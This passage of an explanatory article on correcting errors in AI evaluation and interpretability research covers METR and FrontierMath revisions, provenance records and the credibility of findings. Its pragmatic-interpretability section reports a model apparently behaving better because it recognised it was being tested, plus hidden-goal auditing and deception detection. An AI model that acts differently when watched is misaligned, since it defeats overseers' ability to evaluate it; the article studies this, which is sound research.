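
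In the same post, METR tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, and several of them mattered more than the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |

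In the second row, a better record counterintuitively gives a shorter horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, as the penalty did, and removing them makes it steeper. All of these values lie within METR's confidence interval, which often runs from about half the estimate to about double it. The correction matters more for comparing models than for judging what any one model can do.

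Others have since revised the estimates further. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so difficulty rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His estimates also predicted held-out results better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, an adjustment METR had listed but not made. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's alternatives lowered them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend seems much more reliable than the individual values.

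METR changed the tasks themselves in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. Comparing a new value with one from March would require both models' results on the same tasks.

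### Errors in the test questions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had to correct questions in its FrontierMath benchmark because many of the benchmark's very hard mathematics problems were flawed. The formula for a model's score, the percentage of problems it solves, did not need correcting.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It did not yet have corrected scores, but the announcement gave readers reason to be careful about citing the old ones. A month later it released a second version, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes.

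| | Old set | Corrected | Removed | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In total, Epoch AI changed or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had caused the grader to reject correct solutions, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on that tier. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some of the errors may not have had this effect.

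An earlier correction, in January 2026, shows that some errors take more work to fix than others. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch AI repaired two faulty Tier 4 problems. For one problem only the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and named the five model configurations that had solved it. The other problem had a mistake in its statement, so the stored answers were answers to the wrong problem and could not be regraded. Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two of them solved the corrected version. The weaker models' scores were left unchanged, so each could be too low by one problem, or about two percentage points.

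The page for the old set is still online with "v1, old" in its title, but people can leave out that label when they quote the scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% on the corrected Tier 4 with a score of under 10% for an older model, Opus 4.5, without stating which version the older score comes from. Faulty problems are unlikely to explain a gap that large, though they could easily explain a gap of ten points.

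### What interpretability researchers could copy

Epoch AI's January entry would be a good template for the release notes of a library such as TransformerLens. It lists the fault, the affected models, the rule for deciding what to rerun, and a new version number. An early warning like the one in May is even easier to publish, because it requires no new results. OpenAI did something similar when it disclosed the GELU bug in its neuron data.

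Interpretability researchers could also borrow the design that Eklund and colleagues used. They would run their whole pipeline on many networks with random weights and count the false findings, because a single random BERT can't show how often a method finds something in a network that has learned nothing. The measured rate might not carry over to trained networks, though, since their activations may look quite different from those in random ones. Brain imaging has less of this problem because a resting brain produces much the same noise as a working one.

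METR's chart of old and new values is harder to imitate. METR could make it because it had itself run every model on the same tasks and fitted the same formula to the results. Circuit studies use different tasks, metrics and patching methods, and nobody holds all their data, so fixing one script can't update the field's results. A similar chart could work for a shared benchmark with public SAEs, such as SAEBench.

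Nichols could make his count partly because fMRI papers tend to use a few standard methods and report their thresholds, which others had already tallied. In interpretability, ROME may be the best candidate for a similar count. The ROME bug did the most damage when researchers made many edits to the same model, and a paper's methods section normally says whether they did, so someone could read a random sample of the papers that used ROME and estimate how many are at risk. The same survey would probably fail for an error in a library's attention patterns, because many papers don't give the exact library version they used.

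## How to record which results predate a fix

When a researcher learns that a library had a bug, she has to work out which of her figures it affected. She can do this from her files if she recorded what went into each figure when she made it. The same records let other people check her figures years later.

### A record for every figure

It helps to think of the pipeline as a graph in which every file and number links back to its inputs. A probe's accuracy links back to the saved activations, the labels and the script that trained the probe. The saved activations link back to the model, the sentences and the extraction script.

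Each item in the graph needs a provenance record. For a probe accuracy of 91%, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Commit 4e7a1c, with no uncommitted changes |
| Data | Digests of the saved activations and the label file |
| Model | GPT-2 small, with a digest of the weights |
| Estimator | Linear probe, version 2 |
| Settings | Layer 6, last token, texts of at most 128 tokens |
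| Seed | 17 |
| Environment | Library versions, optional packages, number format, type of GPU |

A commit is a saved snapshot of the code, and a digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes its digest. Digests identify files more reliably than names do, because developers can replace a file and keep its name. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested when two language models favour misleading answers, and recorded the exact model revisions, digests of the weights, library versions and hardware. The project's repository also lists the files behind each reported result.

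Digests can identify the commit that produced a result if it wasn't recorded. Mahale later worked out which commit had produced the 1,320 circuit searches by comparing the uploaded code with the project's history, and all 22 files matched.

Small differences in settings are easy to leave out of a record. Zhang and colleagues have two values, 88.0% and 84.0%, for the share of unsafe requests that the same probe catches on the same benchmark. Both are correct, but the test sets differ because one script assigned requests to the training and test sets using a cleaned-up version of their text and the other used the raw text. Without that detail, a reader would probably suspect a bug.

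Whether an error affects a result can also depend on the software environment. Kim and colleagues traced leaks in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, to code in the Transformers library (they examined version 5.7.0). Information leaks backwards only in texts longer than 256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H. The faulty code runs when certain optional packages that speed up these models are missing, and Kim and colleagues couldn't test the code that runs when the packages are installed. To judge a figure for Zamba2, a reader therefore needs to know the library version, the length of the texts and which optional packages were installed.

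### Marking results as stale

After a fix, the researcher can go through the graph as follows:

1. Find the changed step and the versions of it that had the defect.
2. Mark every output of that step as stale if its record shows one of those versions.
3. Mark every output that has a stale input, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
4. Re-run the stale outputs, inputs first, with the fix as the only change. If a new output is identical to the old one, remove its mark, along with the mark on anything that was stale only because of it.
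5. Compare each reported figure with its old value and label it unchanged, changed or withdrawn.
6. Keep the old values, and leave the stale mark on anything that nobody can re-run.

Finding the affected versions can save a lot of work. TransformerLens had the wrong position setting for Llama 3.1 only in version 2.8.0, so a figure from 2.8.1 doesn't need to be rechecked. A researcher who doesn't know when a defect entered the code has to treat every version before the fix as affected.

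"Withdrawn" applies when the authors no longer stand behind a claim, for example because the corrected number doesn't support it. The procedure also works when an estimator is revised, but the label on the old number should then include the estimator's version and shouldn't imply that the number was a mistake.

### A worked example: the wrong layer

Suppose the researcher discovers that her extraction script saved layer 7's activations labeled as layer 6, because she and the library's developers count layers differently. Her project has six outputs.

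| Output | Recorded inputs | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Saved activations | Model, sentences, extraction script | Stale |
| Probe accuracy of 91% | Saved activations, labels, probe script | Stale |
| SAE | Saved activations, training script | Stale |
| Autointerpretability score of 0.71 | SAE, saved activations, two language models | Stale |
| Plot of the words each neuron promotes | Model weights, plotting script | Not stale |
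| "91%" in the abstract | None | Stale, but not marked |

The activations are marked stale, so the probe and the SAE that depend on them are too, and so is the score that depends on the SAE. The plot is unaffected because it depends only on the weights. It would be stale if the plotting script used the faulty layer numbering from the extraction script.

She typed the number in the abstract by hand, so it has no links and the procedure misses it. If the corrected probe accuracy is 84%, the abstract will still show 91% after the table is updated. To prevent this, she can have the probe script write its result to a small file and have the manuscript read the number from there, which gives the abstract a link like everything else.

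Labelling the other outputs takes some judgement. The probe accuracy has clearly changed. The new SAE's average autointerpretability score might be 0.69, but if scores for one SAE typically vary by 0.03 from run to run, she can call the average unchanged. The old descriptions of individual features don't apply to the new SAE, because its features are different.

She may not have to discard the old SAE, though. It is still a valid SAE for layer 7, so if her question doesn't depend on the layer, she could correct the label and keep it. That wouldn't work if the script had scrambled the activations, as the one in the vision-language project did, because the SAE would then have been trained on a mixture of layers.

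### Revision logs and change notes

Zhang and colleagues published a log of eleven claims they had given up, including the 543-times speed-up, with the reason for each. They also listed the results that remain valid, so readers can tell how far each error spread, and released the old versions of the scripts that the log refers to.

Another of their tables gives the status of each claim, separating claims that the data refute from those the team failed to establish and those it never tested. Readers can't tell which of these applies when a claim disappears from the next version of a paper.

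The second version of *When the next byte's type is fixed* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reviews the first version claim by claim, in 18 entries. The paper is from outside interpretability research and compares rules for choosing the positions at which a language model that reads text one byte at a time runs its largest network. Going by the first label in each entry, nine entries are marked corrected, six withdrawn and three qualified, which means that the claim holds only within stated limits.

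Many of these changes had nothing to do with a bug. Vera Zúñiga made them after an independent review found that the paper claimed too much. The first version claimed that the benefit of a new rule grew with model size. On final answers, the rule's lead over the standard one was 24.8 percentage points in models with 12 million parameters and 29.6 points in models with 50 million, and Zúñiga still stands by both numbers. But the smaller models had run on different GPUs and in different number formats depending on the rule, and the larger ones used a different training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Stale marks would not have exposed this problem, because no input to either number had changed.

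The same list records two statements that Vera Zúñiga withdrew at least partly because no public results file contained the numbers behind them.

In the companion paper *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) reports a software fix and an estimator revision separately. The paper used a public copy of the model BLT-1B that lacked the 512-byte limit on how far back some of its layers can look, and the fix restored that limit. The estimator revision changed how the program chose positions for the large network. The program used to rank all the bytes in a test problem, so a choice could depend on later text. It now applies a threshold fitted on other problems.

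The table shows how much running the large network after every equals sign in worked maths solutions increases the share of calculated results that the model gets exactly right. The increases are in percentage points, for limits that let the large network run at about 15% or 10% of positions.

| Software | Choice of positions | 15% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fix | Ranking within each problem | 21.5 | 27.1 |
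| Without the fix | Fitted threshold | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| With the fix | Fitted threshold | 19.1 | 32.8 |

The benefit is large in every row, so the paper's conclusion still holds after both changes. A claim about how much more the equals sign matters at 10% than at 15% would be less secure, because the difference between the columns varies: 5.6 points in the top row, 1.6 in the middle and 13.7 at the bottom. If the paper had given only the top and bottom rows, readers could not have told how much of the change came from the fix. Vera Zúñiga also points out that one remaining figure, a success rate of about 2% on whole problems, comes from the software without the fix, so readers can see that it is out of date.

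Sometimes the original results cannot be re-run. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) describes a small language model that was given extra training to call external tools, then lost along with the cloud infrastructure that stored it. Santillana repeated the training from a related model that had survived and based the paper's conclusions on the repeat. The original figures are "reported alongside throughout and used for nothing". This lets readers see how closely the repeat matched the original without making the conclusions depend on numbers that nobody can check.

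Kim and colleagues also kept an outdated statement visible. In an earlier draft, they said that four of their own models would not load. In the later version, they repeat that statement, explain the cause, and list the models they still haven't fully tested.

Anthropic's notices on its posts about ghost grads are simpler and only direct readers to a later post. Such a notice takes minutes to write and helps everyone who opens the old page, but people who copied the method before the notice went up won't see it unless they return to the page.

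### Checking the numbers in a manuscript

Zhang and colleagues say they typed no number in the paper or its supplement by hand. Scripts generate every table and figure from stored results, and a published list gives a digest for each file. Another script recompiles the manuscript, checks its numbers against the stored results, and stops at the first mismatch.

Mahale has a similar script for every number in the text. A separate program recalculates all the headline results from the raw data and runs 36 checks on them, all of which pass. It computes the flip rate in three ways, one of which goes through every pair of analyses.

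Such checks can confirm that a number in the text also appears in the results, but not that the sentence around it is true. For example, Mahale's two most common statements about the circuit account for 41% and 28% of the analyses. If the text swapped these percentages, a script that looks for each number somewhere in the results would find both and report no problem.

A script-generated table can be misleading too. One table by Zhang and colleagues compares probes that see the picture, the request or both. Its "synergy" column should show the score of the probe with both inputs minus the better of the other two scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores are 0.9671 with both inputs and 0.9721 with the request alone, so the synergy should be −0.0050, but the table lists −0.0290. The script took the scores from one layer and the synergy from whichever of four layers had the most negative value. Zhang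 and colleagues explain this in the text but left the table unchanged.

Ordinary sentences also go out of date. The supplement says that every split of the data depends on the text of the request. That is wrong for the splits by image, which the paper now relies on for its main comparison. The sentence probably dates from before the team added those splits. A check on numbers would not catch the error, because no number in the sentence is wrong.

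### What existing tools keep track of

Researchers don't have to build the graph from scratch. Several free tools record parts of it.

Snakemake runs a pipeline from a list of rules. Each rule names its input files, its output files and the command that produces the outputs. Recent versions re-run a step when its inputs, settings, script or declared software environment change. After the fix to the layer numbering, Snakemake would list the activations, the probe, the SAE and the score as out of date. But if the mistake was in a helper file that the extraction script imports, Snakemake would not detect the fix unless the researcher had named that file as an input.

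DVC, short for Data Version Control, stores digests of each step's declared inputs and outputs. If a change to a step leaves its output identical, the digest stays the same and DVC doesn't repeat the later steps. Like Snakemake, DVC tracks only the files and settings that someone has declared, so it misses changes to anything else.

DataLad keeps a history of data as well as code. When a researcher runs a command through DataLad, it saves the command with the resulting files, so she can later trace where a file came from or repeat the command and see whether the outputs differ. DataLad doesn't automatically list stale results after a fix, so she would have to search the history for every run that used the faulty script.

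The preprint server arXiv keeps every version of a paper with its date, so readers can usually find the old numbers. It doesn't track which numbers changed or why. An ordinary link opens the latest version, but a citing paper may use figures from an earlier one without identifying the version. Authors can explain the changes in a comment or in the paper, as Vera Zúñiga did, but they don't have to.

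None of these tools can trace a number typed into an abstract back to the probe that produced it. A project can combine them, for instance by using Snakemake or DVC for the pipeline, loading the manuscript's numbers from result files, and adding a change note to each new version of the paper.

### False alarms and the cost of re-running

Suppose a project has 200 commits in a year and only five affect any number. If each commit marks every result as stale, 195 of the 200 alarms are false, and people will start to ignore them. Linking each figure only to the files it uses removes many of these alarms, though renaming a variable in one of those files would still set one off.

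Re-running the changed step and comparing the old and new outputs would settle many of the remaining cases, but this works less well on GPUs. Zhang and colleagues found that two correct extractions from Qwen3-VL still differed slightly because of rounding. The two files have different digests, so a tool like DVC would treat everything that depends on them as out of date. Researchers would do better to compare the final numbers and accept differences no larger than those between repeated runs of the same code. They should set that tolerance before they see the new values.

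The time and money needed to repeat results depend on which step was fixed. In the same project, extracting the activations for one experiment took about three GPU-hours per model and benchmark, but the analyses took seconds, so a mistake in a probe script takes little time to follow up. Training can also be cheap for small models. Vera Zúñiga paid about $19 for 28 training runs of models with up to 54 million parameters. For an SAE with millions of features on a commercial model, the developers may have to choose which results are worth repeating.

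Some fixes don't require a re-run. *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes repairs to three simulation studies in which a language model proposed rules for tasks such as production scheduling. In one study, the program crashed after finishing 37 pairs of problems, each with one problem for training and one for testing. The program was supposed to replace any problem that had no workable schedule, but it did so only for the training problems. After the repair, the team confirmed that all 37 test problems had workable schedules. The corrected program would not have replaced any of them, so the team could keep the existing data.

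Chen and colleagues call this a verifiable non-impact claim because anyone can rerun the check they published. Interpretability researchers could make the same kind of claim about the leak in Zamba2. If every text in a study had fewer than 256 tokens, the leak can't have affected the results, and a script can confirm the token counts in seconds.

Such a check has to cover every way the fix could affect a result. The fix to BLT-1B changes nothing before byte 512, so it can directly affect only the 121 of the 294 test problems that are longer than that. It could still change results for the other 173 through the thresholds, which the program fitted on about 300 training problems. If some of those training problems were long, the fix changed the thresholds too. The graph would show this dependence because it links every test result to the thresholds.

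Chen and colleagues think that when a defect was in the measurement itself, researchers usually cannot claim that it left the results unaffected. In another of their studies, a scoring function altered the data it was scoring, so every proposed rule got the same score. They caught this in a trial run, but if they had found it later, no check on the recorded scores could have shown that they were right. That seems true if only the scores remain, but a researcher who still has the inputs can recalculate the scores. This is often possible in interpretability because the models and prompts are usually still available.

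### Repairs made after seeing the results

Correct fixes can still bias a set of results if people look for bugs only when a result is disappointing. Suppose 100 teams measure the accuracy of a probe, and the true value is 70%. Eighty make no mistake and get 70%. Ten have a bug that raises the result to 80%, and ten have one that lowers it to 60%, so the average is 70%. If only the teams that got 60% look for a bug, and they find and fix it, the average rises to 71% because the only errors left are those that overstate the probe's accuracy.

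Going through the graph helps with part of this problem. Once someone finds a bug, the procedure marks all the affected figures, welcome or not, so she can't quietly re-run only the disappointing ones. It doesn't affect which bugs people look for, so researchers also need checks that run whatever the result looks like. For example, the extraction program used by Zhang and colleagues stops if the three versions of any prompt differ in length.

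Bias can also arise when a mistake has several reasonable repairs. Suppose three repairs give estimates with independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who picks the highest of the three will overestimate by about 1.7 points on average. Real repairs use much of the same data, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, about 0.85 points if the correlation is 0.75.

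Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had this kind of freedom. In a study of payment schemes, the budget was 50, but the rules required payments of at least 60, so no scheme could pass. They raised the budget to 100, though any value from 60 up would have removed the contradiction and their plan didn't determine which to use. They made the change before collecting data, so they couldn't have chosen the value that gave the best results. They argue that undocumented repairs look the same as attempts to get a better result, but they don't measure how often such attempts happen.

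A similar choice arose in Mahale after the results were in, when some confidence intervals turned out to be unusable because the groups behind them contained only two to five analyses. Mahale reports those values without intervals instead of developing a corrected method, because the paper itself advises against picking an estimator in response to a result. This avoids one source of bias, but readers don't learn how uncertain the values are. Another option would be to publish corrected intervals and state that the method was developed after the results were known.

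Santillana doesn't count an early attempt to repair the model as a success or a failure, because the test program turned out to be broken. The attempt had failed all eight test prompts, which would have supported the paper's claim that the eventual training recipe succeeded where others had not.

Readers can judge a repair better if they know when the authors chose it. Mahale keeps an append-only file of departures from the original plan and notes whether each decision came before or after the affected result. Readers also need evidence for the dates. Zhang and colleagues say they can't prove when they fixed their decision rules, and Vera Zúñiga says the commits with the dates are in a private repository. Even a public commit is imperfect evidence, because its date comes from the author's own computer. Chen and colleagues deposited their logs in Zenodo, a public archive that adds its own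 date. That date proves a log existed by then, but not that the authors wrote each entry when they say they did.

### Do these practices reduce errors?

The best evidence in these papers comes from individual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found the mismatched lists because they had written the same calculation twice, and they saw from the old tables that the correction reversed a conclusion. This is good evidence that such practices can catch serious errors, but none of these papers compares error rates in projects with and without these practices.

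Chen and colleagues are open about the limits of their repair checklist. Each of its nine items played a part in at least one of their three studies, but they wrote the checklist after those studies, and no outside team has tried it. Mahale's 36 passing checks are also hard to interpret on their own. They might have caught many mistakes during the work, or they might be unable to detect the mistakes that matter. Deliberately changing a few stored values and counting how many checks fail would help show which is true.

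One way to test whether provenance records and number checks reduce errors is to give several teams the same pipeline with the same planted errors, and randomly assign half the teams to use both practices. Someone who knows the errors would then count the wrong figures in each team's report. This would be fairer than comparing published papers, because careful researchers are more likely to keep logs and would probably make fewer mistakes anyway. The test should also measure how long the record-keeping takes, since few teams will keep it up if it slows every experiment down.

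## What such errors mean for the credibility of interpretability claims

Most readers of an interpretability paper will never rerun its code, so they have to decide how much to trust a result that may contain an undetected error. That depends partly on what made the result convincing. Some researchers think a finding should count only if its authors have tested it against rival explanations and stated how uncertain it is. Others care more about whether it helps people predict or change what a model does.

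### Rival explanations and uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a neural network is an estimate, much like the estimated effect of a drug. Researchers should therefore name the other explanations the data could have supported and say how confident they are in the one they chose.

The most basic alternative is that the network has learned nothing relevant. To test it, researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights. If $n$ of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

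$$p = \frac{n+1}{B+1}.$$

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 20 random copies of the network for each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of places passed in the final layers of Pythia-160M.

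With only 20 copies, failing the test is weak evidence that the network has learned nothing. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so at the usual 5% threshold the trained network has to beat every copy to pass. If a single copy does as well, the p-value is 0.095. BERT's advantage on sentiment grew towards the later layers, and a test with more copies might well detect it.

Comparing the trained network with random copies also protects against some errors. If information about the labels leaks into the test data, the random copies benefit too, and the trained network loses its apparent advantage. Zhang and colleagues might have noticed their reused photographs this way, since a random network can probably also tell photographs apart. But if a script reads the wrong layer, the trained network will usually still beat the random copies, so the comparison won't reveal the error.

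A harder problem is that several explanations may fit equally well. Suppose that each question $q$ about a network has a true answer $a(q)$, and that an explanation $e$ gives the answer $S_e(q)$. If $D$ measures how far apart two answers are, the explanation's average error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(a(q), S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

The task is identifiable if only one permitted explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences that don't matter. An example is the model from the section on circuits, which gives the right name if component $A$ or component $B$ is active. The table shows the model's answers and those that three explanations predict.

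| Removed | Model | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| A | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| B | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Comparing the intact model only with one that lacks both components doesn't show which explanation is correct. Removing one component at a time rules out every explanation except that either component is enough on its own.

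*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the root cause of false discoveries, unstable results and poor generalisation. If that is right, fixing bugs will do little for the field's credibility, because correct code can still return any of several explanations. But non-identifiability can't explain every error. ROME's mixed-up keys and OpenAI's wrong GELU were ordinary programming mistakes that neither better questions about the model nor confidence intervals would have prevented.

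### Trust through practical use

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal.

The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Barez and colleagues point out that the researchers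 could change the model's behaviour without fully explaining how it recognises a test.

On this view, an error in one score matters less because nobody should base their confidence on that score. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction error, but says it learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more by testing the prediction that probes on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and found that they mostly didn't. A mistake in the formula for explained variance would not have changed that conclusion.

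Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make the stronger claim that practical success is evidence that a finding is not an artefact of one analysis. Their examples of well-validated work include the 2022 paper that introduced ROME. But most ROME edits worked despite the faulty code, so practical success did not show that the code was right. Practical testing was still useful, because people found the defect by using ROME heavily enough to notice that single edits could wreck a model.

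An intervention can work for a reason other than the stated one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. It could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from a profession, or "male", in which case there may be no bias. If every example is about a male doctor, switching the neuron off has the same effect under both readings. To tell the readings apart, researchers need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

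Critics worry that practical tests reward the wrong things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers can claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about generalisation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers compare interpretability with methods that take fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, they keep the work that scores well rather than the work that adds understanding. Google DeepMind's team accepts part of this criticism. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

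The team's best response to such errors is a proxy task that tests understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Such a test has a known answer, so a serious bug in the second group's tools would probably keep them from finding the goal.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes explanations as useful models for prediction and control, and Google DeepMind's team asks for falsifiable predictions. The two camps still disagree about methods that work for reasons nobody understands. Such a method may be good enough to audit today's model, but there is less reason to expect it to work on the next one.

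### How much should a possible defect lower confidence?

Suppose a test is positive 90% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A reader who starts out undecided should believe the claim after a positive result with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90.$$

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the pipeline is broken, and that a broken pipeline gives a positive result half the time regardless of the truth. The chance of a positive result is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$ for a true claim and $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22$ for a false one. The same positive result now supports the claim with a probability of only

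$$\frac{0.78}{0.78 + 0.22} = 0.78.$$

The chance that the claim is false has more than doubled, from 10% to 22%. How far confidence should fall depends on what a broken pipeline tends to produce:

| Pipeline | Claim is true, given a positive result | Claim is true, given a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly works | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30% chance broken, then positive 50% of the time | 0.78 | 0.22 |
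| 30% chance broken, then positive 90% of the time | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 30% chance broken, then positive 5% of the time | 0.88 | 0.28 |

The bottom row gives the strongest argument for practical tests. A broken script will rarely produce a vector that makes a model do exactly what the researchers predicted, so the risk of a defect hardly matters when the prediction comes true. A failed prediction is weaker evidence against the claim, because a bug could have caused it.

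The 30% figure is invented. If the chance of a broken pipeline is 5% instead, and a broken pipeline gives positive results half the time, the answer is 0.88, and the difference from 0.90 is too small to matter for most purposes. So the argument depends on how common serious defects are, which nobody has measured.

### When several papers use the same library

Replication normally makes a claim much more credible. If two papers use separate pipelines, each with a 30% chance of being broken, a second positive result raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.78 to 0.93. But if both papers rely on the same library, one defect can affect both. The table assumes that a defect in a shared library gives every paper the same result, which is positive half the time.

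| Papers, all positive | Separate pipelines | Shared library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 10 | More than 0.99 | 0.72 |

When papers use the same library, a second positive result adds little support for a claim, and a tenth makes the claim less credible. A working test that misses a true claim 10% of the time would give ten positive results in a row only 35% of the time, so a broken library that always returns a positive result would explain them better.

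Real papers fall between the two columns. Two groups that ran Llama-2 through an old version of TransformerLens would both have worked with wrong logits, even if their prompts were different. If one of them had only used the library to load the model's tokenizer, the error in the logits wouldn't have affected it. The scoring objective that crashed in all of Mahale's searches can't have produced false agreement, because it gave no results. The crash suggests that nobody had routinely tested that part of the library, or at least that nobody had fixed it.

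A set of SAEs, a file of saved activations or a language model that scores explanations can cause the same problem when several papers share it. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* likewise notes that most of the AI evaluators in that card come from the same family of models, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

When several papers already support a claim, repeating the work once with independently written code may be more useful than another paper that uses the usual library. The repeat doesn't need new data or a new model.

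### Which claims are most exposed?

A defect can ruin one sentence of a paper and leave the next one intact.

| Claim | It can survive | It may not survive |
|---|---|---|
| "This head accounts for 62% of the effect" | Rounding | A wrong denominator |
| "Head A matters more than head B" | The same percentage error in every score | An error that affects only one of them |
| "Some heads copy the name" | Moderate errors in effect sizes | A comparison with random heads |
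| "Strengthening this feature makes the model mention coffee" | A wrong label or layer number | More prompts and random seeds |

Exact percentages are the most vulnerable to errors because almost any defect changes them, though the exact value often matters little. Rankings are more robust when the gaps are wide, but a small correction can reverse a close ranking, as happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

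A claim that a mechanism exists can still hold despite a fair amount of numerical error, because it needs only an effect clearly larger than chance. Claims that a mechanism is absent are much riskier, because broken code often produces no effect. For example, the "genuine absence" Marín reported in Qwen2 plausibly came from reading the wrong piece of a word.

A steering effect is visible in the model's output, so mistakes in an explanation score can't invalidate it. But Lee and colleagues note that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs and may change several behaviours at once. They cite a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat data and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. A finding that steering worked on certain prompts may therefore be sound without showing that the feature represents refusal.

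### Are corrections a good sign?

The number of corrections a group discloses isn't enough to tell whether its checks are effective or its work is full of mistakes, though readers draw both conclusions. Suppose a careful group makes a serious error in 10% of its analyses and catches 80% of those errors, while a careless group makes one in 40% and catches 20%. Both groups will correct 8% of their analyses, but 2% of the careful group's analyses will still be wrong, compared with 32% of the careless group's.

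The groups differ in the share of errors they catch. One way to measure this share is to plant errors and count how many each group finds. Kim and colleagues did this for one kind of defect by planting artificial leaks, which showed them for which models a clean result was informative.

Having two reviewers check the same work independently also makes it possible to estimate how many failures both missed. In Bai and colleagues' audit of 30 projects, the AI system found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had recorded, or 77%. It recorded 118 failures in total. If it also found 77% of the failures that the experts missed, there were about 153 altogether ($118/0.77$). The experts and the system together recorded 138, which would leave about 15 that neither found.

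That estimate is probably too low if both tended to spot the same obvious failures, and too high if many of the system's extra findings were false alarms. Many of the failures consisted of missing error bars rather than wrong numbers. Still, the method needs only two lists and their overlap, so a conference could use it on a random sample of accepted papers.

How authors found their errors also matters. If a group's corrections all follow complaints from outsiders, they are little evidence that its own checks work.

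### Interpretability evidence for regulators

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. The passages Mahale quotes don't mention circuits, but Mahale expects developers to offer circuit analyses as evidence and asks when a regulator should accept them.

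Mahale's proposed rule is that a company

1. lists the analysis choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each;
2. publishes a program that turns any resulting circuit into a statement about the model;
3. runs all the combinations and finds the most common statement;
4. files that statement only if its share of the analyses reaches a required level.

The regulator would not have to decide which analysis is right. Mahale considered required levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. The most common statement about GPT-2 small had a 41% share. The vaguest version, with only two possible statements, reached 73%, which is also below all three levels. Mahale concludes that regulators can measure how much weight such evidence deserves, and doesn't call it worthless.

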